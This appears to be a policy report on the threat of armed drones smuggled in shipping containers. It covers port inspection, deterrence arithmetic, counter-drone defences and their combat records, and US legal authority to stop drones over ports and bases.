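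They tested two arrangements. In the first, modelled on the Container Security Initiative, staff pull selected containers from the storage stacks and take them to a central facility with highly sensitive scanners. With the equipment then in place, this arrangement could inspect at most 5 percent of US-bound containers at the smaller port and 1.5 percent at the larger one.

The second arrangement puts quick drive-through scanners at the terminal entrance and gives a slower scan only to the few containers that trigger an alarm. Bakshi and colleagues found that this could cover all traffic at roughly a tenth of the cost per container of expanding the first arrangement. It also doesn't disturb the container stacks, which matters because terminals plan the order of crane movements closely.

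The result weakens the claim that full scanning must severely disrupt trade. But it depends on the quick scan clearing nearly all containers, and Bakshi and colleagues were considering nuclear weapons. A quick scan for drones would have to recognise shapes among ordinary goods, and if it raised many more alarms, containers would queue at the second scanner instead.

Unexpected delays cost more than planned ones. Bakshi and Gans (2010) cite an estimate that a day's delay costs about 0.5 percent of a container's value. On the $423 billion of annual imports in their example, that would be about $2.1 billion if every container lost a day. If importers could plan for the extra day, their main cost would be financing more goods in transit, about $174 million a year. A short check of every container may therefore do less harm than its opponents fear.

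### Peace, the brink of war and terrorism

A state at peace has the most to lose, because discovery could start a war. If discovery would harm it 99 times as much as a successful attack would benefit it, a 1 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. CBP would exceed that chance by imaging 2 percent of containers at random, if officers recognised nine in ten of the weapons imaged. But such a state has little reason to attack in the first place, so inspection would only partly explain its restraint.

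The calculation changes if the same state expects a war within weeks, because it would soon lose its trade with the United States anyway and would gain much more by destroying warships in port. Discovery would still mean losing the element of surprise. If the gain from success is now four times the loss from discovery, the threshold is 80 percent, far above anything CBP could plausibly achieve at present. Inspection is therefore least likely to deter a state that expects war soon, which is when the danger is greatest.

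Timing is a problem for that state because ocean freight takes weeks. If it waits for the crisis, its containers may arrive too late or meet closer checks. If it ships the weapons years ahead and stores them, it risks discovery in peacetime, for an attack it may never order. Inspection at that stage could deter such preparation even if it couldn't deter an attack on the eve of war.

Whether inspection deters terrorists depends largely on how hard their weapon is to replace. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that random checks would deter a group with a nuclear weapon, because it would not risk losing something so rare and expensive. That is persuasive for a nuclear bomb, but a group that lost a container of drones could buy more, and the authorities are probably hunting its members already, so it has less to lose from discovery. If it would lose only a ninth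 as much from discovery as it would gain from success, it will keep trying until the chance of discovery passes 90 percent.

Shan and Zhuang are somewhat more hopeful. They point out that a group's leaders may fear retaliation even if its members are willing to die, and that a government can threaten a state that supplies or finances the group. That threat has less force against a group that buys its drones in shops.

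### Working out who did it

A government can retaliate only if it knows whom to blame. If it identifies the attacker with probability q and imposes a penalty R, the expected value of a successful attack falls from V to V − qR. If R is twice V and q is 50 percent, the attacker expects to gain nothing even without inspections. If q is 25 percent, with the same R and with L equal to V, the detection probability needed for deterrence falls from 50 percent to 33 percent.

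Shan and Zhuang note that nuclear debris may reveal where the material came from. The wreckage of a drone made from civilian parts would probably reveal less about who sent it, but freight leaves records of the shipper, the factory, the importer and the container's place on the ship. Bakshi and colleagues add that stored scans would help investigators find the point in the supply chain where security failed. An image can be useful even if the officer who first viewed it missed the weapon, but CBP has no such image for about 98 percent of containers.

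Records can also mislead, because the named shipper may be a front company or an innocent business. German authorities took a month to attribute the Leipzig drones to Russia. That is a long time for a government that has to decide whether it is at war, even though it is quick for a criminal investigation.

### One find among ten containers

Even weak inspection can give a warning if an attacker uses several containers. If each container has a 4.5 percent chance of discovery, as in the earlier example of random imaging, officers would find at least one of ten containers 37 percent of the time (1 − 0.955¹⁰). At CBP's current imaging rate, with the same assumptions, they would do so 17 percent of the time.

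On average, though, officers would find fewer than one of the ten. Finding one would stop the rest only if it led to a fast search for other shipments from the same factory or sender. Containers that have left the port are harder to recover, because police have to find them in warehouses and on the road. The search also has to finish before the attack, and the attackers may strike sooner if they hear of the discovery.

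The 37 percent figure assumes that each container's chance of discovery is independent of the others'. This is reasonable for random checks but not for screening, because ten containers with the same sender and similar papers will tend to look equally harmless or equally suspicious. In the extreme case, officers find either all ten or none. The chance of any warning then drops to 4.5 percent, but officers who got a warning would already have found all ten containers.

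If the first discovery would end an attacker's whole plan, the relevant detection probability d is the chance that officers find at least one of the containers. If each container independently has a 4.5 percent chance of being found, d passes 10 percent at three containers and 50 percent at 16. Inspection therefore deters large plots better than small ones, provided that one find does stop the rest.

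### Pushing the attacker elsewhere

CBO warned that scanning many more containers could make other ways into the country more attractive to nuclear smugglers. It listed trucks and trains from Mexico and Canada, tunnels, other commercial ships, private yachts and aircraft. It did not estimate how many smugglers would switch. Attackers using drones could also take the ship route or the inside route.

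In an invented example, an attacker values success at 100 and discovery at −100. With a 20 percent chance of discovery at the port, sending the drones as cargo is worth 80 − 20, or 60. Assembling them inside the country carries a 30 percent risk of discovery and reduces the value by a further 30 whatever the outcome, so it is worth 70 − 30 − 30, or 10, and the attacker sends them as cargo. Once the risk of discovery at the port rises above 45 percent, the attacker switches to assembling the drones inside the country, and the chance of a successful attack falls only from the original 80 percent to 70 percent.

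That is a small benefit for so many scanners. But the attack is now worth only 10 to this attacker, and anyone for whom the inside route costs slightly more will give up. Diversion can also help the defender by exposing the attacker. A state that fires from a ship gives investigators a vessel, an owner and a voyage record, which makes it easier to assign blame. An attacker who works inside the country risks attracting police attention.

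More port inspection would mainly constrain foreign states and groups that cannot operate in the country themselves. It would probably matter very little to a terrorist group that can buy its drones locally.

Ukraine may be an example of diversion. It bribed customs officials before Spiderweb, but the FSB says drones for the 2026 air-base plots flew over the border instead. If that is true, stricter customs checks may have been why, though Ukraine could have had other reasons.

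### Before anyone packs a container

Controls on sales act earlier and affect all three routes. For example, a seller can ask a new customer why it wants several hundred flight controllers. Russell's proposal that drone makers should know their customers would raise C, the cost of the attempt. If L equals V and there is no retaliation after success, raising C to half of V would cut the threshold from 50 percent to 25 percent.

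Screening sales of drone parts is difficult because most large orders will come from legitimate buyers such as farmers' suppliers, film companies and manufacturers. Sellers would face the same problem of too many false alarms as customs officers. A rule in one country also does little if the same parts are freely sold in a neighboring one. Strict controls would work better on explosives, because far fewer people need them. These measures would not stop a state that makes its own drones and explosives, but they could seriously hamper a small group.

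Governments could also limit the weapons themselves. On November 21, 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). An expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript.

The agreement does not commit anyone to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted them, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks take place under a weapons convention with 128 member countries, any of which can block a decision.

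Even a strong treaty would not cover most of what happened in Spiderweb, because people chose the targets, and terrorists would not feel bound by it. Its main value would be to keep arms makers from mass-producing small autonomous weapons that others could buy or steal. Russell's container of a million drones depends on that mass production. To prevent it, the treaty would need the support of the large arms-producing countries, several of which are resisting binding rules.

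## Could defences stop a swarm once it is launched?

If armed drones get past customs or never go through it, only the defences at the target can still stop them. Those defences work well against a few drones at a time, but in a large attack some drones will almost certainly get through. The number depends mostly on how much warning the defenders have and how many drones they can engage before impact. Most of the combat record comes from drones that flew hundreds of miles, which gave defenders far more time than they would have against drones launched from a nearby truck.

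### Finding a small drone

Defenders have to detect a drone, follow it and decide that it is hostile before they can shoot. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (July 2026) compares the sensors used for these tasks.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures what bounces back. It has the longest range, a little over 6 miles for small drones by CBO's cautious estimate, and it works in the dark. But hills and buildings block it, and a small, slow drone can look like a bird or a swaying tree.

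Radio sensors detect the signals that pass between a drone and its pilot. They have a range of about 2.5 miles, and some can also locate the pilot. They cannot detect a drone that isn't transmitting.

Cameras are the best way to tell what an object is. In good light they can spot a small drone about 2 miles away, but fog, rain and smoke cut that distance.

Microphones can detect drones by the noise of their motors. They are cheap enough to use in large numbers, and Ukraine has attached them to mobile-phone towers across the country to track Russia's Shaheds, one-way attack drones of Iranian design. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) describes how this network directs mobile crews to the drones. Microphones would work much less well in a busy port because of the background noise.

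Pettyjohn and Campbell of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommend combining several kinds of sensor. A microphone or radio sensor detects something, and a radar or camera then confirms what it is and where it is going.

Even with good sensors, defenders misjudge what they see. In January 2024 a single drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The base's radar had detected it, but the crew dismissed the signal as too far away, too slow, or possibly birds or trash. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences made the opposite mistake and shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. An American port has airliners, police helicopters and hobby drones nearby, so its defenders could easily make either mistake.

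### Jamming and the radio link

Most small drones need a radio link to their pilot. A jammer overwhelms that link with noise or sends false signals, and the drone then flies home, hovers or comes down. Each use costs little more than the electricity. The equipment is also fairly cheap. Surrounding a base with 12 combined detectors and jammers would cost about $13 million, based on CBO's figures. These jammers have a range of 1 to 2 miles, compared with about 550 yards for a hand-held version.

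Both armies in Ukraine jam drones constantly. By 2023 the US Air Force had put 99 sets of sensors and jammers at its most important bases, though Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them too limited to protect a base on their own. Jamming has an advantage over guns and missiles against many piloted drones at once, because one powerful transmitter can disrupt every drone that uses the same band of frequencies. A jammer that targets drones individually has to keep jamming each one until that drone breaks off its attack.

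Autonomous drones fly without a control link, so defenders have no radio signal to jam, detect or trace back to a pilot. A base that relies mainly on radio equipment would therefore lose much of its warning and its main weapon. Even backup software like Spiderweb's, which takes over when a piloted drone loses its signal, weakens this defence.

Jammers can also disrupt satellite navigation. Russian GPS jamming made most American-made drones ineffective in Ukraine, but such jamming works only on drones that depend on GPS.

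Autonomy has drawbacks for the attacker too. Nobody can correct an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target, and camouflage may confuse its target-recognition software.

### Guns, missiles and interceptor drones

A bullet or a missile works whether or not the drone has a radio link. Prices vary enormously. The prices below are from Pettyjohn and Campbell, in 2025 dollars, except the price of the Ukrainian interceptor drone, which is from CSIS.

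| Weapon | Cost per shot |
|---|---|
| 20 mm gun | $80 a round |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000 to $4,000 |
| Laser-guided rocket (APKWS) | $24,900 |
| Coyote, a US Army interceptor | $126,500 |
| Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile | $480,000 |
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4.2 million |
| SM-6, a naval missile | $5.95 million |

By comparison, a Shahed-136 costs about $20,000 to $50,000 and a good camera quadcopter about $2,000.

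Guns are cheap to fire, even though they use many rounds. The Army's land-based Phalanx fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, so a two-second burst uses 100 to 150 rounds, which cost $8,000 to $12,000. But guns have a short range, and CBO warns that rounds that miss fall back down and may hit people or buildings.

Missiles reach much farther, and they worked in the Red Sea. American forces shot down about 480 Houthi drones there between November 2023 and January 2025, and no Houthi weapon directly damaged a US warship. But the Navy used more than $1 billion of interceptors against drones and missiles, and its secretary, John Phelan, called the remaining stocks "dangerously low".

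For any single shot, Navy leaders are right that the price of a $4 million missile matters less than the ship and its crew, though people often call it absurd to fire one at a $30,000 drone. But the missiles run out. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reported in August that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had drained Patriot stocks in several countries. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) had described the same shortage about a week earlier, when Iran was attacking with drones and ballistic missiles together.

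Ukraine uses cheap drones to intercept attacking ones. Its officials say it built more than 100,000 interceptors in 2025 and that over 60 percent succeed in combat. At $3,000 per interceptor and a 60 percent success rate, destroying one Shahed attack drone costs about $5,000 on average, much less than the Shahed itself. If each attempt is independent, sending two interceptors stops 84 percent of targets and three about 94 percent.

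CSIS concludes that American drone defence should start with a layer like this and keep the expensive missiles for shooting down other missiles. That makes sense for Shaheds, which are fairly large and usually give plenty of warning. The Ukrainian success rate comes from officials with an interest in promoting the idea, and it is little guide to how well interceptors would work against small quadcopters that take off within sight of the target. Against those, an interceptor would have to be in the air already or ready to launch within seconds.

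### Lasers and microwaves

A high-energy laser burns through part of a drone. It needs no ammunition, so each shot is cheap and it can keep firing as long as it has power and cooling. But it has to hold its beam on one drone at a time, for tens of seconds according to CBO. If each drone takes 20 seconds, including the time to re-aim, one laser can stop six in two minutes. Dust, humidity and bad weather also weaken the beam.

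Lasers have been disappointing so far. The US Army sent four 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East in 2024, and soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective, though CBO notes that Israel says it has a working system.

High-power microwave weapons send out a pulse that damages electronics. They can disable many small drones at once, whether autonomous or piloted. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider this the only technology that can stop a large swarm as a whole.

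The pulse weapon has a range of only a few kilometres, so it is proposed as a last layer behind other weapons, and a base would need several. The pulse can also damage friendly electronics, which would be a serious concern in a harbour full of ships and computer-controlled cranes.

The Army had received four microwave prototypes by September 2025 and had tested one successfully at an exercise in the Philippines that May. In July 2026, CBO still described American microwave weapons as under development. By Pettyjohn and Campbell's count, the Pentagon had spent $3.3 billion on lasers and microwaves over ten years without fully fielding any of them.

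Success in an exercise isn't strong evidence that a weapon will work in a war. In 2023 and 2024, an Army brigade in the Middle East tried several counter-drone prototypes that had easily beaten imitation enemy drones in the United States. All of them failed against real Iranian-made drones, and the brigade relied instead on established weapons, mainly the Coyote.

### Shelters, nets, decoys and dispersal

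Some defences don't involve shooting at the drone at all. They reduce the damage it does if it arrives.

Shelters of concrete, steel or earth protect aircraft, fuel and people from blast and fragments. Nets and cages are lighter and stop or detonate a drone before it reaches the target. Soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine use them. CBO says a light protective structure, often chain-link mesh, costs less than $400,000, which is about the price of three Coyote interceptors. Unlike a Coyote, which is used up when fired, the mesh stays in place, and it works without radar or an operator to tell drones from birds.

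Nets and light shelters will not withstand every attack. A heavier warhead can get through, storms damage the mesh, and covering everything on a large base is impractical. Nets and shelters suit a few valuable things in known places, such as parked aircraft.

Decoys are fake aircraft, guns or vehicles. Ukraine has built many out of wood, partly to make Russia waste expensive missiles. If an airfield has 20 real aircraft and 20 convincing fakes, an attacker who can't tell them apart will waste about half of the drones. To fool better sensors, a decoy may also need to give off heat and radio signals like the real thing, which costs more.

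Dispersing aircraft or troops over more sites means that one attack destroys fewer of them, but it also leaves more sites to defend. Most counter-drone weapons protect only the site where they are placed. The Army brigade in the Middle East had too few Coyotes for the eight bases it protected, so it moved the Coyotes between bases almost every day. It could do this because the attacks were small and the roads and skies between the bases were fairly safe.

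The owners of a port or refinery can't disperse it. They can put screens around a few critical pieces of equipment, but most of the site will stay in the open.

### A launch from down the road

Warning time is roughly distance divided by speed. A Shahed-136 flies at about 115 miles an hour, so it takes more than four hours to cover 500 miles. A small drone that takes off a mile away and flies at 60 miles an hour arrives in one minute.

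During those four hours, ground radars and early-warning aircraft can find the Shahed, fighters can intercept it, and gun crews can get into position. With one minute, defenders can use only what is already at the target with a crew ready. Long-range missiles and fighter patrols, the outer layers of a layered defence, are of little use.

Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the brigade's soldiers had between 30 seconds and two minutes to manually detect, identify and engage a drone. Some of their radar software dated from the 1990s and made them click through as many as 14 menus before they could fire.

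Early in the campaign, soldiers at al-Tanf, a base in southern Syria, waited to identify a drone by sight, as their rules required, and the drone hit the base. The brigade later adopted a quicker test based on where an object was and how it was moving. Al-Asad air base in Iraq had flat surroundings and a radar with a range of 12 miles, three times that of most of the others, and at one point the base stopped 39 drones in a row. A better radar would help much less against a nearby launch, because it can't track a drone that is still inside a truck.

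Software could make the process faster, and Pettyjohn and Campbell want the Pentagon to invest in it. But faster decisions can also endanger friendly aircraft, as happened with the F-15Es over Kuwait, and around an American city those would include airliners. Small Wars Journal's *America Isn't Ready for a Drone War* (2026) reports that, partly because of recent experience at the US border, both researchers were still warning in February of gaps in detection, response time and affordable interception.

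Warships lose much of their protection in harbour. Walker points out that a ship at sea can move, keeps its distance from land and has trained people on watch with plenty of weapons. The barriers and patrol boats at American naval bases date partly from the bombing of the USS Cole in 2000. They can stop a boat full of explosives, but a drone can fly over them. Walker wants the Navy to borrow the Marine Corps' vehicle-mounted counter-drone system for its home ports. This seems a sensible stopgap.

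### One hundred drones at once

Suppose 100 drones attack a base with ten launchers. The drones are within range for two minutes, and each launcher needs 20 seconds per engagement. Each launcher can engage six drones, for a total of 60. If 80 percent of engagements succeed, the defenders destroy 48 drones and 52 get through.

If N drones attack and the defence can make C engagements, each succeeding with probability p, then on average N − p × C drones get through, as long as C is no larger than N. These figures are assumptions, not estimates for any real base.

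| Drones | Engagements possible | Success rate | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80% | 84 |
| 100 | 60 | 80% | 52 |
| 100 | 60 | 95% | 43 |
| 100 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| 200 | 100 | 95% | 105 |

With only 60 engagements, better accuracy helps little. Raising the success rate from 80 to 95 percent stops nine more drones, while raising the number of engagements from 60 to 100 stops 32 more. Even with perfect accuracy, 40 would get through. In the top row, 84 drones get through because a nearby launch leaves the same ten launchers 40 seconds instead of two minutes.

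The figure of five drones getting through is an average. If each engagement is independent, the chance of stopping all 100 drones at a 95 percent success rate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170. Defenders would need a success rate above 99.3 percent to have an even chance of stopping them all. A base that must not be hit at all therefore can't rely on shooting drones down.

The example leaves out several factors that would help the defenders. Some drones will crash or miss on their own. Spiderweb used about ten drones for each aircraft it certainly destroyed, so 52 drones might destroy only about five aircraft, and shelters would lower that number. If the drones arrive over an hour instead of together, the launchers can engage many more. A microwave weapon doesn't fit the formula, because one pulse may stop several drones.

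Other omissions make the defence look stronger than it would be. Two crews may fire at the same drone. The launchers may run out of interceptors while there is still time to fire, or the attack may hit the radar that guides them. A true swarm could also divide targets among its drones, so that fewer are wasted on targets already destroyed.

The weakest part of the calculation may be the assumption that each drone is stopped or gets through independently of the others. A jammer tends to work against every drone of a given model or against none of them. A 95 percent success rate could then mean that 19 out of 20 attacks fail completely and that every drone gets through in the other one.

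Pettyjohn and Campbell reached a similar conclusion with a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan, in which three teams defended American forces against Chinese drone attacks. They found that weapons which stop drones one by one eventually run out of interceptors or can't re-aim quickly enough. They scripted the attacks themselves, so the exercise can't show how likely this is. CBO concluded without a war game that even its most complete package for a base, with radars, jammers, interceptors and hand-held devices, could fail if the attack was big enough.

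### Israel, Ukraine and the Gulf

The best result on record is Israel's in June 2025, when Iran launched about a thousand drones at it and the Israeli defence ministry said its forces stopped more than 99 percent of them. Those drones had to fly at least 600 miles over other countries, with Israeli fighters waiting for them on the way.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, starting a war that tested the defences of more countries. Iran responded mainly against the Gulf states, and drones made up about 71 percent of the weapons that CSIS counted in roughly the first week. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) detected 209 drones on the first day and intercepted 195. Reuters (2026) collected figures released by Gulf defence ministries up to March 3, and *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (Breaking Defense,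 2026) gives the UAE's total up to March 8.

| Defender | Period | Drones detected | Drones stopped | Share | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army brigade, eight bases | October 2023 to February 2024 | About 115 | 93 | 81% | Pettyjohn and Campbell |
| UAE | February 28, 2026 | 209 | 195 | 93% | UAE ministry, in Binnie |
| UAE | To March 3 | 812 | 755 | 93% | UAE ministry, in Reuters |
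| UAE | To March 8 | 1,422 | 1,342 | 94% | UAE ministry, in Breaking Defense |
| Qatar | To March 3 | 39 | 24 | 62% | Qatari ministry, in Reuters |

The Gulf states stopped a larger share of ballistic missiles than of drones, even though ballistic missiles are faster and far more expensive. By March 3 the UAE had detected 186 ballistic missiles, and only one had landed on its territory, while 57 drones had. Qatar stopped 98 of 101 ballistic missiles. These countries did better against missiles because they had spent years buying defences against them.

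Fainberg and Fadlon, in *The UAE’s First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, count 2,256 drones intercepted over the UAE by the April 8 ceasefire, which did not last. Using one Patriot missile for each would have cost about $9 billion, against $45 million to $113 million for the drones at Shahed prices. The UAE did not use a Patriot for every drone, and it also used helicopters and fighters, but the comparison shows why they call the cost gap a trap. Ukraine sent 201 advisers to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar that March to help with this problem.

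All these rates come from governments that want to look well defended, and they leave out any drones that nobody detected. Fainberg and Fadlon say interception rates stayed above 95 percent for both drones and missiles, slightly higher than the UAE's own early figures for drones, but they admit that censorship makes the claims hard to verify. Breaking Defense reported that the UAE began to share less data after about ten days, perhaps for security reasons.

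Later totals are even less informative. The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the regional bloc, said in June that its members had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). That total does not give an interception rate without the number launched. Harding (2026), in *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles*, reports an intelligence assessment that Saudi Arabia stopped 252 of 278 Houthi attacks (91 percent) over five months, but the total does not separate drones from missiles.

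Damage on the ground is harder to hide. AP's *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026) used satellite images to check strikes claimed by Iran and its allied militias. Through August 2026, more than 115 drone or missile strikes damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites holding US equipment. The damage included early-warning systems. At least 30 strikes on Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait damaged or destroyed at least 15 hangars.

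*Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft* (Peck, 2026) reports similar findings from a Pentagon watchdog. A Pentagon spokesman told AP that American forces and bases were "well protected".

AP's count shows that an attacker who keeps firing for months can cause serious losses even when the defender's interception rate is high. The count doesn't give an interception rate itself, because it covers only the strikes that did visible damage. It also combines drones and missiles, so it can't show how many drones got through. One strike that was certainly by drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on March 1.

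The Gulf figures are also national totals. The UAE faced an average of about 160 drones a day across the whole country, which is very different from 100 drones reaching one airfield within two minutes. None of the sources describes Iran's drones coordinating with one another, so these were mass attacks rather than swarms, and there is no public record of defences facing a true swarm in combat.

### Interceptors or concrete?

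The Pentagon has to decide how much to spend on shooting down drones and missiles and how much on surviving them. Walton and Shugart argued in *Concrete Sky* (Hudson Institute, January 2025) that the United States had badly neglected shelters. They described American airfields as "generally unhardened and highly vulnerable to small strikes" (quoted in The Japan Times, 2025).

China, by contrast, has more than 650 hardened aircraft shelters and almost 2,000 lighter ones at its 134 air bases within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, according to the study's figures in The Washington Times (2025). In CNAS's *The United States Can't Afford to Not Harden Its Air Bases* (2025), Walton and Shugart calculate that the concrete China has used on its air bases could pave a four-lane highway from Washington to Chicago.

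Walton and Shugart think the imbalance makes war more likely. Walton estimated that China would need about three-quarters as many munitions to neutralise American and allied airfields as it would take to neutralise China's, which gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's 'Aircraft Shelter Gap' with China Creates a Flaw in Deterrence*, Shugart blamed the gap on an Air Force culture of buying aircraft rather than building shelters, and on Congress approving construction money in a separate bill.

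Critics of shelters usually argue that a heavy, accurate missile can go through the roof. Shelters also don't protect the runway, or aircraft once they come out to fly. Interceptors protect everything within their range, and crews can move them to wherever the danger is. The Mitchell Institute's *Fighting the Air Base* (2024) had already argued for combining dispersal, interceptors, hardened buildings and the means to repair a base after an attack. Pettyjohn and Campbell broadly agree. Few people in this debate want only shelters or only interceptors, so the disagreement is mainly about how to spend additional money.

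The objection about the roof is much weaker for small drones, because most of them carry only a few pounds of explosive. If shelters and nets prevented 80 percent of the damage, the 52 drones that got through in the earlier example would do about as much harm as ten would do to aircraft in the open. Improving the launchers' accuracy to 95 percent would still let 43 through. The 80 percent is an assumption, and it would be lower for a bigger warhead, but better accuracy would be the more useful improvement only if the shelters were very poor.

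Cost supports the same conclusion. CBO estimates that its full package would cost $74 million for one base, plus $5 million a year to maintain. For 100 bases, that would be $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year. The same $74 million would buy at least 185 light protective structures. Most of the equipment lasts only four or five years, so protecting 100 bases for a decade could cost nearly $20 billion. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than CBO's estimate for imaging every container at American ports, although the package would help against drones from any source.

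For aircraft parked at known bases, nets and shelters should probably come first. They work even when a nearby launch leaves no warning, and they don't run out. Interceptors and, if they prove effective, microwave weapons matter more for whatever can't go under a roof, including crowds, ships and most of a port.

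## Who may stop hostile drones over ports and bases?

A port could buy radars, jammers and interceptors and still have nobody on site who may legally bring a drone down. US law treats drones as aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a federal crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. Congress has exempted the armed forces, a few federal departments and, since December 2025, trained state and local police, but not port operators or private security guards.

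### What the law forbids

Jamming is illegal under a different statute, Section 333 of the Communications Act, which bans wilful interference with licensed radio signals. A jammer aimed at a drone may also disrupt other users of the same frequencies.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that wiretapping laws may apply when police track a drone by intercepting the signals between it and its pilot. Taking control of the drone through that link may break the law against computer hacking. Radars and cameras raise fewer legal problems because they don't read anyone's communications. A port can usually watch a drone arrive, but it has few legal ways to stop it.

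### Who has an exemption

The armed forces have the broadest powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, they may track a drone, warn its operator, jam it, seize it or use "reasonable force" to destroy it. These powers apply only at sites in the United States that the Secretary of Defense has designated and that serve one of the listed missions. The earlier text listed nine missions, including nuclear deterrence and air defence. In December 2025 Congress added other bases closed to the public, if the Secretary certifies each one as critical to national defence.

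The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security got similar powers in 2018. Homeland Security includes both CBP and the Coast Guard, so federal officers at a port may be able to stop hostile drones. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, widened these powers and extended them to state and local police.

Police officers must take an online course before they may detect drones and warn the operators. To bring a drone down, they must complete a two-week residential course at an FBI school in Alabama, and they may use only approved types of equipment. By July 1, 2026, the school had trained 61 officers from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies.

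Before each operation, an official at the police agency must sign a plan, and the agency must notify the FBI's training centre. A critical infrastructure site can get a standing plan that lasts up to a year. This suits a stadium or a port where trained officers already have equipment in place. It is little use elsewhere, because police can't complete these steps after the drones appear.

All these powers are temporary. *Termination* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the date below on which police powers expire. *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, an AAAE bulletin for airport managers, gives the date for Homeland Security's powers.

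| Who may bring a drone down | Statute | Where or when | Powers end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 10 U.S.C. 130i | Designated bases and other assets in the United States | December 31, 2030 |
| Homeland Security and Justice | 6 U.S.C. 124n | To protect designated sites, enforce the law or protect the public | September 30, 2031, for Homeland Security |
| Certified state and local police | 6 U.S.C. 124n, as amended by the SAFER SKIES Act | Credible threats to people, infrastructure, large events or prisons | December 31, 2031 |
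| Port operators and private guards | None | Nowhere | Not applicable |

### Seventeen nights at Langley, a week at Barksdale

In December 2023, drones repeatedly flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. The Air Force confirmed the incursions the following year, saying that the drones varied in size and design and that none had appeared hostile. Walker gives a more dramatic account in an opinion article, describing dozens of twenty-foot drones on 17 consecutive days. He writes that the base commander cancelled training flights and moved F-22 fighters to another base. He also says the drones often continued south over Naval Station Norfolk, the home port of about 75 ships. Nobody has publicly established who flew the drones.

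The law was probably not the only obstacle at Langley. The statute allowed reasonable force at designated sites and let the Secretary of Defense, in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation, define what counted as a threat. It didn't require a base to wait until a drone attacked. But it is unclear from public accounts whether the Pentagon had designated Langley, and a commander unsure of his powers will hesitate to fire over a populated area.

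Barksdale, a Louisiana base for nuclear-capable bombers, had a similar problem in March 2026. Autonomy Global's *Drones Over There, Headed Over Here* describes waves of 12 to 15 drones over sensitive areas for nearly a week and at least one order to take shelter. Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the US homeland, sent the only portable counter-drone kit it had for use inside the country.

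These details are second-hand, from documents that ABC News and other outlets reported on. The documents apparently also described long-range control links and resistance to jamming, which would make hobbyists less likely to be responsible. The suggestion that the operators were testing the base's security is inferred from the drones' unusual lights. Retired Major General James Poss suspects a foreign state or its proxy, but he offers no direct evidence. Autonomy Global calls the drones "swarms", though flying in waves doesn't show that they coordinated with one another.

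Nuclear deterrence is the first mission on the statute's list, so Barksdale is a poor example of a base without legal protection. If the Pentagon had only one portable kit to send, a shortage of equipment may have mattered more than legal limits. Neither account mentions anyone bringing a drone down.

Sometimes the authorities don't notice a drone flight. In 2024 the FBI arrested a Chinese national, Fengyun Shi, who had used a drone to photograph the Newport News shipyard, which builds the Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines. According to Walker, investigators found out only because he had flown the drone into a tree.

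### Five hundred flights over Port Canaveral

Port Canaveral in Florida recorded more than 500 drone incursions in 2025, or about ten a week. *Statement of Commissioners Harvey and DiBella on the Seaport Security Act*, which gives the personal views of two members of the Federal Maritime Commission, notes that some drones flew over military and aerospace operations and over cruise terminals that serve up to 60,000 passengers a day. The count shows that people routinely fly drones over the port, but not how many meant harm, since an incursion could also be a tourist filming a cruise ship.

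Ports may soon be able to apply for no-fly zones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule that would restrict drone flights around ports and other critical sites, as Congress instructed in 2016. The Maritime Executive's *Ports Call for More Authority to Restrict Drones* lists eight requests that the American Association of Port Authorities made in June 2026. The association wants a simpler application process for ports that already meet federal security rules, and zones that extend over berths and shipping channels. It also wants port authorities to be able to apply for the whole port, so that each tenant doesn't have to apply separately.

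Its most specific complaint is about the height of the proposed zones, which, according to WorkBoat, would generally stop at 400 feet unless a site has structures taller than 300 feet. Many ports have cranes only 150 to 250 feet tall, so a drone could legally film them from above the zone.

An attacker would ignore the zone at any height. The zone could still help defenders, because if law-abiding pilots stay away, the remaining drones are more likely to be a threat. But as the association points out, the rule would not let ports detect or disable drones.

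The Seaport Security Act, H.R. 9229, would let certain seaports and the FAA detect, seize and disable unauthorised drones. PortNews' *FMC leaders back US bill giving seaports power to disable drones* (2026) reports that the bill would cover ports that handle at least a million tons of cargo a year or regularly embark passengers on multi-day cruises. Offenders could face civil fines of up to $25,000 and, for flights meant to cause damage or help terrorists, up to ten years in prison.

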